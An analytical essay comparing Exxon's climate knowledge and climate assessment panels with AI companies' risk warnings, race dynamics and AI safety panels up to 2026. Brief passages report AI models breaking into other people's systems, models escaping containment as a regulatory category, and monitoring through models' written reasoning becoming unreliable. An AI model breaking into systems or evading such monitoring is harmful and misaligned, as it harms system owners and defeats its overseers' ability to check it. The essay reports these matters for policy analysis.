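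In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of greenhouse gases would differ from those of 450, because the models "simply are not that good". But according to Supran, Exxon's own scientists had calculated in 1982 that the higher concentration of carbon dioxide would bring 1.3°C more warming. The modern formula gives almost the same answer. It multiplies log₂(600/450), about 0.415, by a sensitivity of 3°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, which gives 1.2°C. Tillerson was talking about effects in general, which are harder to predict than temperature, but he blamed the models, and the models had predicted temperature well.

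ExxonMobil published a formal critique of the first study and accused the researchers in its publicity of manufacturing their science. Supran told the Senate that the company had not disputed in its critique how he and Oreskes classified any of the statements. A company spokesman responded to the second study by saying that ExxonMobil's understanding had "developed along with that of the broader scientific community", according to the news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. This is largely true but does not help the company, because if ExxonMobil kept pace with other scientists, it knew in 2000 what they had concluded by 1995.

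Supran is a researcher who also opposes the company, and he told the Senate that its executives had lied. But his main findings do not depend on his opinion of them, because the advertisements are public and anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

### AI developers' warnings, 2015 to 2026

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wanted governments to regulate it. That December he helped found OpenAI. The founders reasoned, roughly, that somebody would build such machines anyway, so it had better be people who took the danger seriously. Dario Amodei and several colleagues reasoned similarly when they left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 the heads of both companies signed a one-sentence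 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

AI developers issued warnings and released products more often in 2026. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei described the money to be made from AI as a "trap" that makes it very hard for civilization to put any restraints on the technology. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes two weeks in June in which Anthropic called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" and Altman proposed an international body with the power to slow development. In the same two weeks, Anthropic released its most capable public model yet, and Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially to go public.

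In July, more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins the same month.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its systems at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards, and monitoring means checking that it does. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. He expected and hoped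 for voluntary slowdowns, and he wanted safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the front of the field. OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, and Nolan reports that it had begun training a much more powerful one on 28 August.

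Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic within two days of Pachocki's essay. He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them and were "locked in a race to get there first". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* also quotes his claim that the teams building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

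Two people who still worked at Anthropic then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, not a calculated result like Exxon's 0.20°C per decade. It is good evidence of what people inside the company think but weak evidence of how likely the catastrophe is.

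On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports his argument that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic employees, including desks and laptops. He also asked the United States to consider waiving antitrust law so that companies could agree on safety standards. He asked democracies to seek an understanding with authoritarian states so that Chinese companies would not speed up while American ones held back. Altman quickly agreed to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

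### Sincerity, marketing, regulation and cover

Anthropic writes about risk and regulation much more than OpenAI does. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count of the words each company and its chief executive had published that year, including official statements, social media posts and articles. Five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 in every 1,000 of OpenAI's. The newspaper counted words about danger together with words about policy, so a complaint about a regulation could add to the total just as a prediction of disaster could. The count also stops in June, before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and Pachocki's essay, and it does not explain why the companies differ.

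The simplest explanation for the warnings from people at AI companies is that they are sincere. Altman published his warning before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI model to promote. Hubinger and Marks confirmed the most damaging part of a former colleague's attack on their own employer, which is hard to explain as marketing. Coxon gave up his job about a month before Anthropic hoped to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, although he may have kept any shares he already had. People who keep building AI can still be sincere, because they think a less careful company would otherwise take their place, although this belief is also very convenient for anyone who wants to continue.

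Others call the warnings marketing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. The company withheld the model from general release while defenders made repairs. Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A warning that a product is dangerously powerful does advertise its power. Quartz read even Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement". According to Gulf Times' *The moral of the Fable*, the investor David Sacks has accused Anthropic of "doomerism", or frightening the public while releasing ever stronger systems.

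In mid-June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, and some technologists blamed Anthropic's own warnings. The order covered the company's foreign employees, so Anthropic suspended access for everyone (Duque, *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order promising light regulation. If the warnings were marketing, they may have been very expensive, because the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models (Axios, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026).

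That episode is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears. The government's stated concern was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and the parties dispute the facts, so the warnings may have mattered little. Even if they mattered, Anthropic may not have foreseen the ban, and the warnings could still have been advertising that it misjudged. The episode does show that companies take a risk when they promote software with warnings that could alarm a government.

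A company might also warn of risks to get rules that hinder smaller rivals, which can less easily afford evaluators and lawyers. Some Slashdot readers suspected this. But AI companies do not lobby as a bloc. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Their election money is divided too. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with over $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The oil companies' money went overwhelmingly to one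 side. Supran estimates that fossil fuel interests spent $2 billion lobbying Congress between 2000 and 2016, ten times what environmental groups spent.

The best evidence that Anthropic also acts in its own interest is a draft law it circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent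 risk within 72 hours, but they would not need a licence, and the companies could pay them.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that was already before Congress. The draft would require the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer and its users, but critics noted that it did not tell the court to weigh any reasons for blocking the model. It would also override several state laws on advanced AI without letting the Commerce Department set stricter standards later. Hashim does praise its provisions on security and on models that escape containment. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the text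 did not include everything the company wanted in law and promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

Hashim's explanation for the draft is persuasive: the government had just shut down Anthropic's main products, and the company wrote a bill that would make another shutdown hard. The bill is not evidence that the company's warnings were a pretext, because a company that wanted no regulation would not have proposed compulsory outside evaluation. But the draft does show a company's fear of AI conflicting with its fear of the government. In September Amodei said that AI which improves itself must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and in October his company was circulating a bill under which officials would have to persuade a judge that disaster was imminent.

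Warnings can also protect the company that issues them. The Next Web suggests that they may serve as "reputational insurance", letting a company say later that it told everyone. Some warnings are legally required. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks to its business, and Nolan notes that for AI companies these may include existential ones. A warning in a prospectus protects the company against investors who complain that nobody told them, but it could expose the company to claims from people its product has harmed, because it proves that the company knew. Shell's planners anticipated this problem in 1998. In a scenario that Supran quotes, violent storms hit the American east coast in 2010, and campaigners sue the oil companies for ignoring what scientists, "including their own", had been saying for years.

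These motives probably coexist in the same company. The evidence for sincerity is strongest where individuals lost something by speaking. Marketing explains the style and timing of some announcements, but not why Hubinger would admit that his employer has no plan.

### Why a rival may ignore a warning, or speed up because of it

Whatever the motive, a warning has to persuade the other companies in the race, and they have reason to be suspicious. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats this as a game between two labs. Each has a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project, and whether to show its evidence to the other. The argument runs as follows:

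1. A lab's tests turn up signs of an imminent risk. A safety project would reduce the risk but take time and money, and the rival might pull ahead.
2. The lab would be safer if both acted, so it can share its evidence. But it would also gain if the rival alone slowed down, and the rival knows this.
3. The rival therefore suspects that the lab has exaggerated, and treats the evidence as weaker than it looks.
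4. Both labs are afraid of losing their place, so each sets the level of risk at which it would act too high ever to be of use. Even a compelling warning then fails to make them act together.

The paper calls this outcome a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in its current state after conditions have changed. Here, the labs keep racing after the evidence has turned against racing. A lab might try to escape by sharing only its most alarming results, but this can make matters worse, because a rival that suspects the results were selected will trust them less. The remedy is for the rival to be close to verifying the evidence for itself.

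Altman's remark in April about fear-based marketing is what the model predicts from a competitor. In September he agreed to Amodei's proposal within hours. Between those dates, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each found their own AI models breaking into other people's systems, so none of them had to rely on a rival's claims. The timing fits the model, but public pressure and the upcoming share sales could also explain the change.

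Ding's model reaches a gloomy result for the opposite reason: the rival fully believes the warning. When a lab finds proof of a dangerous capability, warning others lets defenders repair the weakness. But it also suggests that the lab is ahead, because advanced projects find dangers more often. Let m be the rival's estimate of the chance that the lab is ahead. Catching up is worth v_H to the rival if the lab is ahead and v_L if it is not. Speeding up brings a loss of c, plus a further expected loss of h from the confirmed danger. The rival gains by speeding up when m is greater than (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L). Labs that are ahead have the most to lose from a chase, so they keep quiet more often.

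In an invented example of this result, 60% of the labs with proof of a danger are ahead, and a rival gains by speeding up only if m is above 40%. A warning is worth 2.8 units to a lab and takes anywhere from 0 to 10 units to prepare. A leading lab loses 4 units if it is chased, and any other lab loses 2. Under Ding's formulas, 8% of the leading labs and 18% of the others issue a warning, and the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. If a government raises the reward for warning from 2.8 to 4.2, these shares grow to 12% and 27%, but the rival speeds up after three-quarters of the warnings. Leading labs still issue 40% of the warnings, so an observer who looked only at who was warning would not notice that the race had become faster.

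Ding does not conclude that labs should keep quiet. If a lab's only reason for warning is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when the resulting repairs reduce the risk by more than rivals racing to catch up would increase it. It is not known whether any of this has happened. Ding notes that the effect of Anthropic's April announcement on OpenAI's plans, if any, cannot be determined from the public record, although OpenAI started work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

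*Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes related research that models trust between firms. In the model, every stable outcome under low trust is a race that ends in disaster, while high trust makes it very unlikely that two rational firms will race forever. Clark concludes that any hope of slowing down depends on arrangements for sharing information openly. Exxon's rivals never faced this difficulty, because they could read about the greenhouse effect in a journal without having to trust Exxon.

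### How far "Exxon knew" applies to AI

The two cases are most alike in what the companies did after the warnings. Exxon kept selling oil after its scientists had warned of catastrophe, and AI companies have kept training larger models after issuing such warnings themselves. The AI companies have sometimes held back. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, and Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause some training after the July incidents, but by September both were reportedly working on more powerful models.

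AI developers control more of the evidence about the risks of their products than oil companies did. Exxon could not have hidden global warming, because Keeling's measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide were public and universities had their own climate models. Outsiders cannot test an AI model that a company has not released, and they depend on the company to tell them what went wrong in its laboratory.

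The comparison mostly fails on concealment. Exxon's scientists published their research while the company's advertisements denied its implications, so the public could read the evidence but not the company's honest opinion of it. The heads of AI companies state their opinions of the risk publicly but keep much of the evidence private. A government that had heard nothing from Exxon could claim in 1988 that the oil industry had never raised the alarm, but no government can claim that about the AI industry.

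This judgement rests on what has come out so far. Supran and Oreskes could show that ExxonMobil misled people only because they could compare its internal papers with its advertisements, and nobody outside the AI companies can yet make the same comparison. Marks's remark that senior employees are the most worried is some reason to want one, since the companies' private estimates may be worse than their published ones. Exxon's 1977 briefing took 38 years to reach the public. The evaluators whom Amodei and Altman have agreed to admit could inform the public about the AI companies much sooner, if the companies let them publish what they see.

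## Dissent inside the assessment bodies (climate 1983 to 1995, AI 2023 to 2026)

Few politicians read climate papers or a company's internal documents. They appoint an assessment body, a panel that reviews the evidence and reports to them, and often read only its summary. The panel's members may disagree with each other, with the summary published in their name, or with the governments that asked for it. In 1983 an American panel on carbon dioxide published a calm summary, and historians later accused its chairman of slanting it. In 1996 critics of the IPCC made the opposite accusation, that a scientist had deleted his colleagues' doubts. The two panels on AI have faced few such accusations, but the United States withdrew its support from one and voted against the other.

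### The writing of *Changing Climate*

In 1979 President Jimmy Carter proposed an $88 billion programme to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, which would have released more carbon dioxide than the fuels Americans were already burning. Several scientists protested. Congress approved a synthetic fuel programme in 1980 but also ordered the National Academy of Sciences to study carbon dioxide, including its economic and social effects. The Academy appointed a committee under William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution. Its members included Revelle, the climate modeller Joseph Smagorinsky and two economists, William Nordhaus of Yale and Thomas Schelling of Harvard. The members divided up the subject and wrote separate chapters.

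The natural scientists predicted a large change that nobody could yet detect. In *Effects on Climate*, Smagorinsky repeated the Charney group's estimate of 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide, an estimate he had rechecked with a second panel. Revelle predicted that the sea would rise about 70 centimetres in a century and might rise much faster after that because of changes in Antarctica. Gunter Weller's group searched the temperature record and could not confirm that carbon dioxide had caused any of the warming so far.

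The economists asked how soon atmospheric carbon dioxide would double and how much that would matter. Some earlier forecasters assumed that fuel use would keep growing by 4.3% a year, which would bring the doubling by about 2035. Nordhaus and Yohe (1983), in *Future Paths of Energy and Carbon Dioxide Emissions*, built a model of the world economy in which fossil fuels become more expensive as they run down and people switch to other energy. They chose ten uncertain quantities, such as population growth and the cost of extracting fuel, and gave each a low, a medium and a high value. This produced 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible futures, from which they sampled up to 1,000.

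In Nordhaus and Yohe's projections, carbon dioxide reached 600 parts per million, their definition of a doubling, around 2070 on average. They put the chance of a doubling before 2035 at 1 in 20, before 2050 at 1 in 4, and between 2050 and 2100 at 1 in 2. They stressed that these figures reflected judgement. They had used the spread of published estimates as a measure of the real uncertainty, and had widened some of the ranges by almost half because experts tend to cluster around the current consensus.

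They also found that, of the ten quantities, how easily an economy can replace fossil fuels with other energy contributed most to the uncertainty. With that contribution set at 100, the share of emitted carbon dioxide that stays in the air contributed 44. Natural scientists had been debating that share since Revelle's work in 1957.

Schelling wrote alone about what warming would mean for people. He pointed out that the world would be very different in fifty or a hundred years and would have different problems. He considered migration and adaptation alongside emissions cuts, and did not accept that the remedy had to involve fuel just because fuel was the cause. An earlier Academy panel he led had argued for patience in 1980: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

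A reader of only Smagorinsky and Revelle could reasonably conclude that emissions should fall before the damage became visible, because the ocean delays the warming. Nordhaus and Schelling gave reasons to think there was time. Jesse Ausubel, who worked for the committee, drafted a ninety-page synthesis of the chapters, which Nierenberg edited. The synthesis kept the scientists' estimates of the warming but largely followed the economists on how soon anyone needed to act. In the preface, Nierenberg asked for "concern, but not panic". The committee wrote that "we may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined", but recommended research and no early change in fossil fuel use. It also suggested that gases other than carbon dioxide might be easier to control first.

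### The Environmental Protection Agency's report of the same week

Two days before the Academy published *Changing Climate* in October 1983, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released its own report, *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?* EPA staff expected 2°C of warming by 2040 and 5°C by 2100. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Greenhouse effect' poses serious problem, EPA says* described the report as the government's first warning of serious consequences and said the effect would start changing life on Earth within a decade. The EPA also projected that the sea would rise 48 to 380 centimetres by 2100. Revelle's estimate was near the bottom of that range.

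The two reports hardly differed on policy, however. The EPA's analysts found that only a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would make much difference, and that even a ban would only reduce the warming in 2100 from 5°C to 3.5°C. They considered a ban politically and economically impossible, so they recommended research and preparation for a warmer climate.

The White House still treated the EPA's report and *Changing Climate* as rivals. George Keyworth, President Ronald Reagan's science adviser, dismissed the EPA's report as alarmist, and the administration cited *Changing Climate* as evidence that the agency had exaggerated. Smagorinsky agreed about the numbers, telling an audience in Ohio that the EPA had been "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". Officials could therefore reject their own agency's warning by quoting a more respected panel, and politicians kept using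 *Changing Climate* to justify waiting.

The Academy's dates have held up fairly well. At its recent pace of roughly 2.5 parts per million a year, carbon dioxide would reach 600 in the 2090s, later than Nordhaus and Yohe's average but within the period to which they gave even odds. Others in the 1980s expected faster change. In 1986 James Hansen of NASA calculated that greenhouse gases would double by the late 2020s if they kept growing at the then-current rate, according to *Swifter Warming of Globe Foreseen* (2014), a repost of a news story from the time. Whether it was wise to wait depends not only on the accuracy of the carbon dioxide forecast but also on how much harm the warming does and how long it takes to replace power stations.

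### The dispute over Nierenberg's summary

Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008) that by 1980 scientists were moving towards a consensus that warming was a serious problem, and that Nierenberg rejected that view for political reasons. In their account, he sided with the economists, wrote a synthesis that played down the physical scientists' findings, and took the most optimistic view where the evidence was uncertain.

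Nierenberg's son Nicolas and two co-writers used the same archive to reply in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel 2010). They concluded that the whole committee had agreed with the synthesis, and showed that some of the case against the chairman rested on misreadings. For example, a remark that carbon dioxide was "not particularly different" from other disturbances came from a memo about the difficulty of forecasting, not the danger. The chairman had brought in economists because Congress had asked for a study of economic effects, not to dilute the science.

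The clearest disagreement in the committee's minutes was among natural scientists, not between physicists and economists. The ecologist George Woodwell thought deforestation was releasing between 1.8 and 4.7 billion tons of carbon a year, while others thought the world's plants might be absorbing carbon overall. The committee settled on about 2 billion tons, the most that was consistent with models of the ocean and air. Woodwell's higher figure would have made the long-term outlook slightly better, because it implied that less of the carbon dioxide from fuel was staying in the air.

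Outside reviewers mostly approved of the draft, but two objected for opposite reasons. One wanted the committee to do more to calm what the reviewer saw as extreme visions in Congress and the press. The other, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that the draft gave an impression of "let's cool it" and wanted a prominent recommendation for nuclear power. Oreskes and colleagues emphasised Weinberg's letter and inferred that the committee had ignored it. That inference is weak, because Nierenberg and colleagues found no record of the committee's answer to any reviewer.

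The charge is stronger on the committee's statement, in the summary, that the climate record made the lower end of the 1.5 to 4.5°C range more probable. Oreskes and her co-writers said that Nierenberg had added this without evidence. He had taken it from Weller's group, but the committee stated it less cautiously than the group had. The group reasoned that climate sensitivity had to be below about 3°C if the pre-industrial carbon dioxide concentration was well under 300 parts per million and if nothing else had interfered with the warming. The concentration was indeed low, at about 280, but sulphate pollution had offset some of the warming, and the IPCC's best estimate of sensitivity is now 3°C.

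John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, told Oreskes in 2007 that he would never have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection, and that "people of this caliber are not easily cowed". Perry was remembering events from 24 years earlier and defending a process he had run, but a letter he wrote to Nierenberg in November 1983 supports his account. In it, he joked that everyone liked the report and nobody was picking a fight.

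The documents therefore do not support the claim that Nierenberg imposed his view on unwilling colleagues, but they do support a milder criticism of how the committee divided its work. It left the whole question of what warming would do to society to Schelling alone. Nierenberg and colleagues argue that the chapters could hardly conflict because each covered a different topic, but this also means that no natural scientist had a chapter in which to argue that the damage would be intolerable. The members could all sincerely endorse a summary whose sense of urgency came mainly from one of them.

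Nierenberg's later career made the charge easier to believe. In 1984 he founded the George C. Marshall Institute with the physicists Robert Jastrow and Frederick Seitz, and the institute went on to dispute the evidence for human-caused warming. But his later career is weak evidence of what his committee thought in 1983.

### Santer and chapter 8

The IPCC gives governments more power over its summaries than the Academy did. Scientists write the long chapters and draft a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates must then approve line by line. For the second assessment, Benjamin Santer of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory led chapter 8, which covered detection and attribution.

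Much of his evidence came from "fingerprint" studies, which compare an observed change with the patterns that different causes would produce. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, while extra carbon dioxide warms the lower part and cools the stratosphere above it. The observed pattern looked more like the effect of carbon dioxide, especially once researchers included the cooling from sulphates.

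Delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid in November 1995 to approve the summary. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, tried to weaken the statement on human influence. The delegates argued at length over one adjective before settling on "discernible", and the approved sentence reads, "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." After the meeting, Santer revised his chapter in response to comments from reviewers and governments, and removed its closing summary because the other chapters did not have one.

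When the full report came out in June 1996, Seitz attacked Santer's changes in the *Wall Street Journal*. Seitz was a former president of the National Academy of Sciences but had not worked on the report or attended the meeting. He listed sentences deleted from the chapter, including one saying that no study had positively attributed any of the observed change to human causes. He wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies, had already accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing".

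The deletions did happen, and the critics had some reason to be suspicious. Shortly before the Madrid meeting, the US State Department had written to the IPCC asking that chapter authors change their text after the discussion there. The IPCC's rules were also vague about what authors could change at that stage.

But Seitz was wrong about what the changes did. Santer's October draft, written before any delegate had debated it, already concluded that the evidence pointed towards a human influence. In the published chapter he still warned that attribution was not certain, and he devoted about a fifth of the text to uncertainties. About forty other scientists who had worked on the report signed his reply. The political pressure in Madrid had come mostly from countries that wanted a weaker statement. Santer did remove some of the chapter's bluntest expressions of doubt, which gave his critics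 something to quote. The IPCC later appointed review editors to check how authors respond to comments.

Patrick Michaels and Paul Knappenberger made a better scientific objection in *Nature* that December. They pointed out that a fingerprint study by Santer and colleagues used data from 1963 to 1987, and that part of the match weakened over a longer period. Santer's group replied that the overall pattern, including the cooling of the stratosphere, remained. This exchange about whether the finding was true got far less attention than the accusation of tampering.

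### The International AI Safety Report

After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, Yoshua Bengio became chair of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who, with Hinton, helped develop the methods behind current AI, had already called publicly for more caution. The report's interim version appeared in May 2024 and its first full edition in January 2025. Bengio's team published two shorter updates before the second edition in February 2026.

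Specialists draft the sections of the International AI Safety Report, and senior advisers, outside reviewers and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations comment on them. A secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute supports the work. The nominees can object to a passage, but the writers have full discretion over the content and, unlike in Madrid, no delegates go through the summary line by line. The writers make no policy recommendations. They can also react quickly. When OpenAI announced much better test results for its o3 model after the first edition's deadline, Bengio added a note saying that the risks might be greater than the main text implied.

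The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts without taking sides. The second edition covers the split over loss of control and a similar one over jobs, where some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over and others expect lower employment and wages. It also lists what researchers do not know. The advisers to the first edition included both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions of catastrophe, so a text that took either man's side would have lost the other's support.

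This method is honest, but it does not quantify either the risk or the disagreement. Nordhaus and Yohe gave rough odds in 1983, and the IPCC uses a fixed scale on which "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. A minister who reads that experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible cannot tell whether they are evenly split. Surveys of researchers are meant to supply that information.

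Thirty countries, including the United States, China, India and Britain, nominated advisers for the first edition, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. Governments that nominated advisers supported the exercise but did not necessarily accept every finding. The United States gave its support under President Joe Biden. Bengio published the first edition nine days after Donald Trump returned to office, and two weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States did not back the second edition, but China, Britain and the European Union still did.

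### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up a broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The UN chose its 40 members, who include Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel may not deal with military uses of AI. The Assembly asked it for an annual summary that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, to be presented at a new forum for governments. The forum's first session was scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva.

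The Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on its members. The Assembly approved them 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This objection concerned the UN's role in AI and came before the panel had made any findings.

### Who disagrees with whom

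In 1983 natural scientists estimated how the climate would change, and economists judged whether people could live with it. The dispute over loss of control of AI is mainly among computer scientists, who disagree about whether the danger exists at all. Economists are prominent in the debate about AI and jobs, where they can make an argument like Schelling's for adaptation. Adaptation would help much less against a system that nobody can switch off, so an economist who wanted to reassure readers about loss of control would have to argue that it is improbable or far away.

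The climate disputes over whether a summary misrepresented its contributors' work have no known counterpart in AI, and no contributor to Bengio's report appears to have publicly accused him of distorting theirs. His team's procedure makes such a dispute less likely, because the people who write the sections also control the summary and can say openly that experts disagree. The lack of complaints is only modestly reassuring, because Oreskes, Conway and Shindell made their accusation 25 years after *Changing Climate* appeared, using archived papers, and the drafts and reviewers' comments for the AI reports are much more recent.

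The clearest dissent in the AI case is between panels and governments. *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), a guest post at Watts Up With That?, a website known for rejecting mainstream climate science, argues that national interests largely determine how far governments depart from scientific assessments. It also argues that governments exaggerate the risk from climate change but dismiss the risk from AI. The point about national interests fits both cases well, since Saudi Arabia and Kuwait sold oil and the United States is home to most of the leading AI companies. The claim that governments exaggerate climate risk does not fit the early record. In 1983 the White House preferred the calmer of two reports, and in Madrid the governments that pushed hardest wanted weaker wording.

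The procedures also give a government that objects different options. Saudi Arabia could bargain over an adjective in Madrid, but it could not easily disown the sentence after accepting it. The United States had no such veto over Bengio's text, so it could only comment on drafts or stay away. Its absence left the findings as the scientists wrote them, but without the endorsement of the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies.

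## The jumps in public attention of 1988, 2023 and 2026

Assessment reports have few readers outside governments and universities. Many Americans first heard of the greenhouse effect in news about the drought of 1988. Many people first heard that AI might cause human extinction in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Press coverage of global warming was falling by 1991, and people were talking less about extinction from AI by 2024. Attention to AI risk jumped again in September 2026.

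### Downs's issue-attention cycle

This pattern is older than either case. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to most American domestic problems passes through five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the city riots of 1965 to 1967, suddenly make the public aware of the problem. People are alarmed but confident that the country can solve it quickly.
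3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions, as car use does.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies created at the peak mostly survive, and average attention stays higher than it was before the discovery.

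Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if it came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting in itself. Global warming in 1988 met these conditions fairly well, but AI risk meets them less well because new AI products keep the technology in the news even when nobody is discussing catastrophe.

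Downs also assumed that a problem is usually worse before the public discovers it than afterwards, as he believed was true of poverty. But carbon dioxide levels kept rising after 1988, and AI models kept improving after 2023. Public interest in either could fade, but new events were likely to revive it.

B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of the theory on the American government. It found that organisational activity in a policy area peaks at the same time as public concern or just after it. If that is right, people who want a new agency or law should have their proposals ready before attention jumps.

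### The summer of 1988

When polled, most Americans called global warming a serious problem long before they paid it much attention. *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025), a history from the American Institute of Physics, cites two early polls. In April 1980, 65% of Americans said the effect of rising carbon dioxide on the weather was a very or somewhat serious problem. In May 1981, only 38% said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. The questions differed, but the gap suggests that many people expressed concern about something they had first heard of from the pollster.

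James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee in November 1987 that major climate changes were certain, but reporters took little notice. He suggested to the staff of Senator Timothy Wirth that the hearing might have had more effect in hot weather, so they arranged the next one for the summer. By June 1988, heat and drought were threatening crops in much of the United States. The temperature in Washington reached a record high on 23 June, the day of the hearing.

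Hansen (1988) testified in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* that the global temperature had risen about 0.4°C above its 1950 to 1980 average. He put the probability of a chance warming of that size at about 1%, and therefore had "99 percent confidence" in "a real warming trend". This was a claim about detection, and it depended on how well a few decades of records captured natural variation.

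He attributed the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence", though he gave no percentage, partly because the stratosphere seemed to be cooling while the ground warmed. He admitted that such details were only beginning to emerge from the data and that some did not match the prediction. But in his opinion, the greenhouse effect "is changing our climate now". The first IPCC report was more cautious two years later.

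Hansen also said that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect, but he estimated how the effect would change the odds of a hot summer. He defined a hot summer as one that would have ranked among the hottest third between 1950 and 1980, so the chance of one in that period was 33%. In his model, the chance in Washington rose to between 55% and 70% by the 1990s.

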